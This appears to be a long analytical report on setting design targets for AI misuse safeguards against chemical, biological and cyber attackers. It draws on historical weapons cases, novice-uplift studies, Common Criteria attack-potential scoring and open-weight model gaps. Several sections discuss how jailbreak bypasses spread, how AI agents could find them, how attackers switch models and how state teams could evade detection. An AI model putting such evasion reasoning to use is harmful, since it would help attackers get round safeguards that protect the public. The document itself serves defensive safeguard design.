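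Anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and two senators in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council committee, which had reviewed the science at the FBI's request, found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, but some of his colleagues continued to doubt his guilt.

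If the FBI was right, the attacker had expert skills, one person's salary, and access to a well-equipped laboratory through his employer. Otherwise, the attacker's resources are unknown. So even a long and expensive investigation may not establish an attacker's class.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Former officials put the programme's staff in the tens of thousands. The government supplied money, scientists and legal cover for many years.

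The table places the three cases on the IEC attributes, with skills specific to weapons in place of skills specific to control systems.

| Case | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Fit with the IEC levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Sophisticated in chemistry, much weaker in biology | Extended | Specific in chemistry, limited in biology | High | IEC SL 4, except for its biological skills |
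| Anthrax letters, on the FBI's account | Sophisticated | Low personally, but with an employer's laboratory | Specific | High | None: too skilled for IEC SL 2, too poor for IEC SL 3 |
| Soviet programme | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific | High | IEC SL 4 |

Only the Soviet programme fits a level in every respect, and it isn't typical of states. Iraq's biological programme, which the government hid from UN inspectors until 1995, was far smaller. A developer who plans for states with the Soviet programme in mind will underestimate how much a smaller programme could gain from AI. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical programmes. Anthropic thinks access to the raw capabilities of leading models could accelerate these programmes.

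Aum doesn't fit the three classes used for AI misuse either. Like the well-resourced team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, it falls between a skilled individual and a state programme. The suspect in the anthrax case does fit the skilled individual class, but he would be an unusual case for an AI safeguard, because an army microbiologist would probably pass the checks for vetted access and wouldn't need a jailbreak.

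These cases are well known partly because the attackers got so far. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from a database of plots by people and groups outside governments. The database includes only plots with an apparent intent to release an agent.

| Type of plot | Plots | Attackers used an agent | At least 100 casualties |
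|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

Just over 2% of the 518 plots caused a hundred or more casualties. The database can't include undiscovered plots, but most of the known ones failed or ended in a small attack. Most known weapons seekers were therefore much less effective than Aum, although the figures don't show whether they lacked skill, money or persistence.

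### Commitment without money

IEC 62443 pairs low motivation with low resources and high motivation with extended resources. This pairing may suit industrial sabotage, where an organisation that badly wants to damage a plant will probably fund the attempt, but it doesn't suit a lone person with modest savings who is willing to spend years on an attack or die in it.

Researchers who test AI models already plan for such people. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties at a public event. Each participant received about a page on the attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, based on real types of attacker. No IEC level describes this attacker, because he has the resources and skills of SL 2 and the motivation of SL 4.

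Common Criteria doesn't score motivation, but it does score time, and a committed attacker can work for longer. The sample target for a novice allows four weeks, which accounts for 4 of its 5 points. If the novice works for more than six months, time scores 19 and the total rises to 20. The sample skilled individual, who has three months, scores 17. A persistent novice would therefore rate above the skilled individual, despite having fewer accounts and no skill at defeating safeguards.

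That ranking could be right if persistence makes up for lack of skill, since people can learn a lot in six months. But it could also result only from the way the points are added. Testers would have to give novices months to work on a safeguard to find out, and published tests have mostly used experts for hours or days. Meanwhile, a developer can keep commitment separate by stating how long each class will persist and testing whether a longer limit changes the result.

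Commitment also affects which safeguards deter an attacker. The German guideline assigns lower levels to traceable attacks, which makes sense if attackers fear prison. Identity checks may deter a curious or half-hearted user of an AI model. They will do less to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, although they may still help the developer notice that person in time.

### What novices gain

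The largest measured gains come from tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI models and with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

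Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also answered, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That figure is self-reported and concerns models from 2025, and the questions came from biology tests, so it doesn't show how the participants would fare against today's classifiers if they made openly harmful requests.

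Laboratory work gave a different result. In the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked participants to do five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no protocols and no help from other people. Half could use leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the others had only the internet.

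Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but chance could explain the difference (P = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it.

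The two studies are consistent if novices lack more than information. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling skills are easier to learn by watching. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, though newer models may do so less often. Participants also did not face several obstacles that a real attacker would, such as finding a laboratory and keeping the work secret.

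Gupta and colleagues tested planning, which comes between answering questions and doing the work. Their participants produced 527 usable sets of plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Participants had at most some relevant coursework, and none was required for the nuclear scenario. One group planned with a pre-release model, another used a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI.

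An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and the biological plans showed the least concerning results. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, so expert-level instruction didn't reliably lead to a better plan. After the developer, Amazon, retrained the model and updated its filters, the radiological result fell below the threshold too.

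Because nobody carried out the plans, these results depend on experts' estimates. The sessions also lasted only six hours on the first day and four on the second, while a committed attacker could revise a plan for months.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial from November 2026, in which 20 people planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus, ten with a model called Beam and ten with Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 on the experts' scoring scheme and the Beam group 0.4, though one outlier had a large effect. No group worked without a model, so the trial can't show what either model added, although the report concludes that neither materially helps novices.

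### What skilled people gain

There is much less evidence about people with relevant training. Gupta and colleagues excluded them, reasoning that such people can already plan or carry out an attack and that most developers' policies are about whether a model enables people who previously couldn't. Excluding them makes the effect on novices easier to measure, but the first assumption is doubtful. Aum's scientists had training, money and years to work, and their biological weapons still failed. In the ladder example, people like them are just below the gate, where a modest gain matters most.

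Trained biologists have done better with newer models in planning exercises. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. None produced a complete protocol.

Anthropic asked experts to rate the help given by the later Claude Mythos 5.1 from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

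These ratings come from very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. With three ratings, one unusually harsh or generous expert can change the overall result.

Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist's team beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. AI may let a trained scientist work almost as well in a neighbouring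 field as in their own. For weapons, this would widen the class of skilled individuals to include people whose training is only loosely relevant.

Skill also affects how much of the model's advice a person can use. Anthropic's testers found that the model gave optimistic plans, guessed some quantities and sometimes got them wrong by a factor of ten. People who knew enough to challenge it caught these errors more often, while the others carried them forward. So a model can give a novice more new information and still help an expert more in practice.

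An early trial showed weak signs of the same pattern. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 on 50 biology experts and 50 students, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the gain over the internet as at most mild and not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. In the same year, RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between attack plans from teams with and without AI. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

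None of these trials included a state programme or anything like one. Claims about how much AI would help a state with its weapons are based on expert judgement and on how the models perform in other tests.

### What banned accounts show

Developers can also observe the real attackers they catch. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

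Risk formulas often multiply such components, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues avoided this because they wanted an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a dangerous program to score above zero despite having no harmful intent. The drawback is that their score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. Removing skill from the score did not change the order of the six highest-risk users. The number of attack techniques a user tried correlated about as weakly (0.27).

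What users did with the model was more informative. The 54 who used it to move from one machine to others inside a network they had broken into had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The user with the maximum score of 100 was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. This user tried 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users, but had built a system in which the model carried out much of the attack by itself.

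The share of users with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with live attacks, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

For cyberattacks, this is evidence against a scale on which skill and danger rise together. But Anthropic included only accounts it had caught and could describe in detail, so the sample leaves out skilled users who hid their purpose. If they were also the most dangerous, the true correlation would be higher.

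There are further reasons not to apply the results to people who seek weapons. Much of a cyberattack takes place on computers, where the model can do the work and the developer can watch some of it. A weapon also requires materials and laboratory work, which leave little trace in a chat. A hacker finds out within seconds whether a program runs, whereas someone following a bad laboratory protocol may lose weeks. A hacker's technical skill may also help in getting past the safeguard, while a microbiologist's training helps little against a classifier.

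The two groups also have different reasons to use AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, expect attackers to adopt it when it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. Criminals who run thousands of scams benefit greatly from lower costs and more targets. Someone planning a single attack with a weapon gains much less from repetition and may care more about whether the method works.

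Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) measures uplift by how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's work. These measures suit an operation that was already under way, but for a weapon the main question is often whether the attacker could have succeeded at all without the model.

### When a bounding case is enough

A defender of the three classes can reply that a design target only needs a bounding case, an imagined attacker at least as strong as anyone the safeguard should stop, and that this attacker doesn't have to be realistic. Engineers design a bridge for more weight than they expect it to carry, without describing any particular lorry. Nuclear regulators similarly set a "design basis threat", which specifies the attackers that a plant's operators must be able to defend against.

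Treating the target as an upper bound is a good answer to the complaint that real novices vary. The target covers both a bored student and a committed extremist, as long as neither has more time, skill, knowledge, accounts or tools than it allows. It doesn't cover a novice who exceeds it in even one respect that helps against the safeguard. For example, the developer would have to extend a four-week limit to cover an extremist who works for ten months.

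None of the three classes fits a group like Aum well. Such a group would exceed the sample limits on time, accounts and tools for a skilled individual. The state programme target would easily cover it, but no developer can credibly claim to meet that target. A fourth class for well-resourced private groups would describe Aum better, but it would still be hard to test, because an expert with specialised tools, four months and fewer than 100 accounts already scores 27 points. That score is Beyond High, which is above the highest Common Criteria evaluation level.

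The anthrax case shows a different limit, since bounding evasion skill doesn't help against someone who has permission to use the model. The target for a service's vetted zone therefore needs its own bounding case, a qualified researcher with genuine credentials and a harmful purpose. Stricter identity checks won't stop this person, so the developer would have to rely on monitoring, limits on what each researcher can access, and supervision by the researcher's institution.

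When choosing the most capable class of attacker its safeguards must stop, a developer must also consider how much the model helps each class. If a model can't help a trained microbiologist, a safeguard that stops only novices may be enough, as Anthropic judged for its 2025 models. Once a model can substantially help skilled people, a target based on novices is too weak, even if novices still gain more. The developer therefore has to reconsider the class for each more capable model.

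A safeguard built for stronger attackers usually blocks more legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier that flagged these questions, which cut diversions by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design because sophisticated attackers can make harmful work in these fields look like ordinary research.

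Finally, a bounding case, like any attacker grade, leaves out the number of attackers. The sample novice target allows one person in fifty to succeed. At that rate, the safeguard would fail about once every five years if ten novices a year made a serious attempt, and about twenty times a year if a thousand did. Most of those who got past it would still have to make a weapon, and the laboratory trial suggests that few could.

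## How shared methods and AI help weaker attackers

A novice who copies a bypass from a website can get past a safeguard that only an expert could have defeated the day before. The novice is still in the same attacker class, with the same training, money and motivation, but the safeguard may no longer meet a design target based on that class. AI can have a similar effect by supplying skill. An attacker can also avoid a strong safeguard by choosing another model.

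### Copying a known bypass

The hypothetical bypass described earlier scored 18 points because it took an expert three weeks, thirty accounts and specialised tools. Suppose the expert posts working instructions online, and somebody with no special skill spends an afternoon following them with an ordinary computer and two accounts. The table shows how this scores under the general Common Criteria points and under the smart card points, which score finding an attack separately from repeating it.

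| Factor | General table, finding it | General table, repeating it | Smart card table, identification | Smart card table, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **1** | **13** | **5** |

With the instructions, the attack scores 1 point in the general table, so the service now fails at every level, even though the developer hasn't changed it. It also misses the sample novice target, which allows no known bypass below 10 points.

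The smart card method adds the points for the two phases. The total of 18 puts the service in the band that withstands Basic attackers, yet a person with no skill can defeat it in an afternoon. ENISA adds the phases because together they make up the complete attack. The sum helps a buyer who wonders whether anyone will ever develop the attack. Once someone has published it, the sum overstates the protection, because 13 of the 18 points are for work that nobody has to repeat. A developer that wants to stop novices from using a bypass already in circulation should look only at the exploitation points. It would have to set its own threshold for them, since the official bands apply only to the sum.

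According to the Common Criteria guidance, readily available information can "substantially enhance the attack potential of a given attacker". The internet makes both vulnerability reports and sophisticated tools easy to find. An evaluator can account for this by treating the attacker as stronger or the attack as easier, and should reach the same verdict either way. A pre-release assessment of what a novice can do should be updated after a bypass has spread.

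In the conference slides *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) points out that when an attack requires more attack potential than the claimed level covers, the evaluation doesn't improve the product's security. A developer that targets only novice attackers and leaves the 18-point bypass open is relying on nobody publishing it.

Ruiz Gualda also questions why evaluators at the two lowest levels needn't know about conference papers and university theses, since real attackers can read them regardless of the level the product claims. He thinks laboratories should do better than outsiders when a product is in a restricted environment, but will struggle to compete when attackers have free access to it. Attackers have that kind of access to a public AI service.

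Different people can also publish different parts of an attack. Common Criteria warns that a system may deserve a lower resistance rating than any of its weaknesses suggests alone, because one weakness can make another easier to exploit. A developer that scores each reported bypass separately could miss this.

### Repairing a hosted service

Unlike a smart card manufacturer, an AI developer can close a bypass for all its users at once and ban the accounts that used it, so the 1-point score might apply for only a few days.

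Two examples from ENISA show when a quick response is enough. In one, a card contains only its owner's keys, and the system deactivates them within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is then no longer practical, even if it extracts the keys. In the other, the card contains keys that the whole system shares, and a thief can use them for fraud even after the owner has blocked the card. Extracting those keys may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

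Help with a weapon can resemble either case. If each step in the laboratory raises new questions, the attacker needs advice for weeks, and closing the bypass cuts off that advice. Someone who needs 100 answers and asks five questions a day would have only 15 if the bypass were closed after three days. But someone who can ask all 100 questions in an afternoon and save the answers has what they need before the repair, which then protects only against later users. If the attacker publishes the answers, people who read them don't need the model.

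The developer also has to learn that the bypass exists. Its staff can read a public forum as easily as an attacker can, so the most widely shared methods should be the easiest to find and block. A bypass shared in a small private group may last much longer, though it reaches fewer people. Attackers have good reason to keep quiet about a method that works, but they can also use one that someone else published for amusement or reputation.

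A design target can cover this by limiting how long a known bypass may keep working. For example, it could require that any bypass a novice could repeat from instructions stop working within three days of its publication. Testers could find a new bypass, use it without warning the monitoring staff, and time the response. This would measure detection and repair together, but it would give little evidence of how quickly the staff notice a method that attackers use sparingly.

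### AI as a source of skill

AI can supply skill even when nobody has shared a method. The clearest recent measurement comes from cryptography and involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove that a message is authentic) designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that one researcher working with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the type of cryptography HAWK uses. The model's agents worked mostly independently, and the human input was largely project management.

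The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no deployed system used HAWK. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the finding as a sign of both AI's promise and the difficulty of designing lasting security.

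Common Criteria excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from its vulnerability analysis, so no laboratory would score this attack. The standard's scoring factors can still show what changed. The middle column assumes a specialist who would need more than six months without AI.

| Factor | Specialist without AI | Anthropic's researcher with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over six months (19) | Under a week (1) |
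| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) |
| Knowledge of the product | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary (0) | Unnecessary (0) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Specialised (4) |
| **Total** | **25** | **8** |

The total falls from Beyond High to Basic. Nobody knows how long a specialist would have needed, because the reviewers didn't work on HAWK full time during the two years. The equipment score is also debatable. If the model counted as bespoke because few people had access to anything as good, the second total would be 11, which is Enhanced-Basic.

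Neither total includes the $100,000. The smart card guidance has price bands for equipment, but ENISA says they cover the purchase price of a tool, not the cost of an attack, so they don't suit a model that people pay for by use. The lone attacker with $7,500 in the planning study by Gupta and colleagues couldn't have afforded this work, but a crime syndicate could have. If the same work cost $5,000, the score would be no lower, but the lone attacker could afford it. A scale for misuse safeguards probably needs a separate factor for money.

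An AI agent good at finding jailbreaks would affect the hypothetical bypass in a similar way. Suppose anyone can download the agent, and it finds the bypass within a week but still loses thirty accounts to bans. The attack would then rate 5 points for a novice, 1 for time and 4 for accounts, so most of the remaining protection would come from the bans. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system suggests that such an agent is feasible, though outsiders can't download that system.

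AI is most useful to an unskilled person who can check its work. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so the researcher could confirm that it worked. In another project, the same model took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, according to Anthropic. A person looking for a jailbreak can see immediately whether the model has answered, but can't check a laboratory protocol so easily. AI may therefore help novices get past safeguards sooner than it helps them make weapons. For the same reason, the HAWK result is only weak evidence about biology.

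When Common Criteria evaluators examine a product built on an already certified component, they can skip weaknesses in the component that were public before its evaluation, unless exploiting them has clearly become significantly easier, for example through new technology. A developer could partly account for such changes by applying the same exception to its own list of known bypasses, rescoring the ones it had considered too difficult whenever a much more capable model comes out.

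### Moving to another model

The researcher who attacked HAWK worked for the company that made the model. An outsider who wants help with a weapon, or with defeating another model's safeguards, can look for a less protected model. In its tests, FAR.AI found large differences between the leading providers, so an attacker who fails with one has reason to try another.

The attacker's total effort is then the lowest available across all models:

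effort = minimum over models of (time to evade the safeguards + time to do the work with that model)

Suppose the best model's safeguards take an attacker 40 days to evade, and the work then takes 20 days. A weaker model has no safeguards but makes more mistakes, so the work takes 35 days. The attacker chooses the weaker model and finishes in 35 days instead of 60. If the best model's developer doubles the time needed to evade its safeguards to 80 days, its grade may improve, but the attacker still needs 35 days. A high grade for one service therefore doesn't limit the total risk from AI.

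Open-weight models are the extreme case, because anyone can download and run them. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026, working draft) explains that users can leave out any filters the developer would normally run. Refusal training is part of the weights, but people can reverse it with little loss of ability, and versions without refusals are already widely available. Once the weights are public, the developer can apply only one of the five safeguards in the sample vector, refusal, and can't rely on it. The developer also can't recall copies of the weights, which can remain in use indefinitely, whereas smart cards expire.

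How much an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far these models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general capability index. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks a similar gap on its own index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of tasks models can complete. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, both measure the gap in cybersecurity.

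| Source | Basis of comparison | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the US leader | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | The most capable at each time | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
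| AISI | Cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open and closed models changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew over the following weeks because no better open model was released. Over the longer term, the gap seems to be shrinking. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, and Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

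A gap of a few months can still mean a substantial difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Raschka also notes that his method would miss any more capable models that developers haven't released.

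None of these comparisons measures help with biological or chemical weapons. They do suggest that, for attackers willing to switch models, a strong safeguard on a closed model delays access to a given level of ability by roughly three to seven months, unless open-weight developers withhold the dangerous part of that ability. For example, Amazon Ergo scores about as high as Claude Fable 5, which withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. An attacker who needs general ability at that level can now use Ergo instead, though Fable 5's safeguards still protect any capabilities that Ergo lacks.

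Estimates of uplift depend on which alternatives a developer counts. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a fixed 2023 baseline, which works for deciding whether a capability is dangerous. To estimate how much one company's safeguard reduces the risk, an analyst has to account for what attackers can already download.

Safeguards on hosted models still have some value against people who could switch to another model but don't. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, and their users had chosen its service even though other models were available. The most capable open-weight models also need specialised hardware, as Rescorla notes. This is a bigger obstacle for a novice than for a well-funded group, although a novice might find a company that runs an open model for its customers.

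Rules aimed at closed models don't stop attackers from using open ones. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions benefits of openness, including easier collaboration and models that users can adapt to their needs. Restricting open models would sacrifice some of these benefits and, in Rescorla's view, wouldn't stop illicit users from obtaining the capable ones already in circulation.

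### What a target against states could mean

A state programme can also switch models, but it has less need to because it can employ people to defeat safeguards. The low marginal cost that RAND describes for break-ins would probably apply to their work too. If a jailbreaking team costs $5 million to set up and $20,000 for each new bypass, the first bypass costs $5.02 million, but the average over a hundred bypasses is $70,000.

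An attack potential score doesn't show how hard a bypass is for a particular attacker. An 18-point bypass is a serious project for a lone expert but routine for an agency that already has the staff and tools.

Rescorla concludes that it isn't practical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. One reason is that people can phrase a request in endless ways, and a model may respond differently to the same words, so neither training nor filters can catch everything. Rescorla considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective, but says attackers and defenders keep overtaking each other. Rescorla also argues that well-funded attackers can switch to an open model, so the best a developer can do is force them to use a slightly older one.

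For weapons, Rescorla would therefore put most of the defence in the physical world. Governments can restrict the materials for chemical and biological weapons, watch for attempts to buy them, and try to detect orders for dangerous synthetic agents. How much AI matters also depends on whether knowledge is what the attacker lacks. Rescorla cites an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature, although obtaining the nuclear material would have been much harder.

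The argument is a strong reason not to promise that safeguards will keep states out altogether, but a weaker reason to abandon safeguards against them, because a delay of several months can matter if defenders use the time, for example to prepare a vaccine or a detection method. Physical controls are also limited against states, because a government can make its own materials and license its own laboratories, and its police won't investigate a programme it has authorised. Other countries would have to rely on intelligence, inspections and export controls.

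A developer could still set useful targets for three things: delay, detection and vetted access.

Delay means making each bypass expire quickly, so that a state can't stockpile them. If a bypass works for only a week, a year of continuous access takes 52 of them. At $20,000 each, they would cost about $1 million, which wouldn't deter a government. But each search for a new bypass gives the developer another chance to notice suspicious activity. If every search had an independent 5% chance of exposing the operation, 52 searches would carry a risk of about 93%, compared with 5% for a single bypass that worked all year. The real risk would be lower if the team learned to avoid detection.

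A detection target would limit how long such a team can use the service unnoticed. According to RAND, most advanced hacking operations last for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer that has found no attackers can't assume there are none. The developer could run exercises in which testers with genuine identity documents, inside knowledge and specialised tools try to get sustained help. The target might be that no more than one team in ten remains undetected for 30 days. Showing this at the usual 95% confidence level would take 29 exercises with every team detected in time, or 11 for a less demanding limit of one in four. The exercises would test the developer's monitoring against a capable team, but they wouldn't show how often it would miss real states, whose methods the testers don't know.

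If only vetted institutions can use the full model, and the public service runs one without the most dangerous capabilities, a state that defeats the public filters gains less. The developer can then concentrate its inspections and monitoring on those few institutions. A state could still set up a convincing institute or recruit someone at a real one, so the target could also require human review before any one institution explores more than a set part of a weapons pathway.

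A combined target might require the developer to notice sustained misuse within 30 days, close the route within three days, and keep specified capabilities off the public service. It would also need to expire once an open-weight model offers the same capabilities, because the developer could no longer delay a state's access to them. The developer should then apply the target to whatever its newer models can do beyond that.
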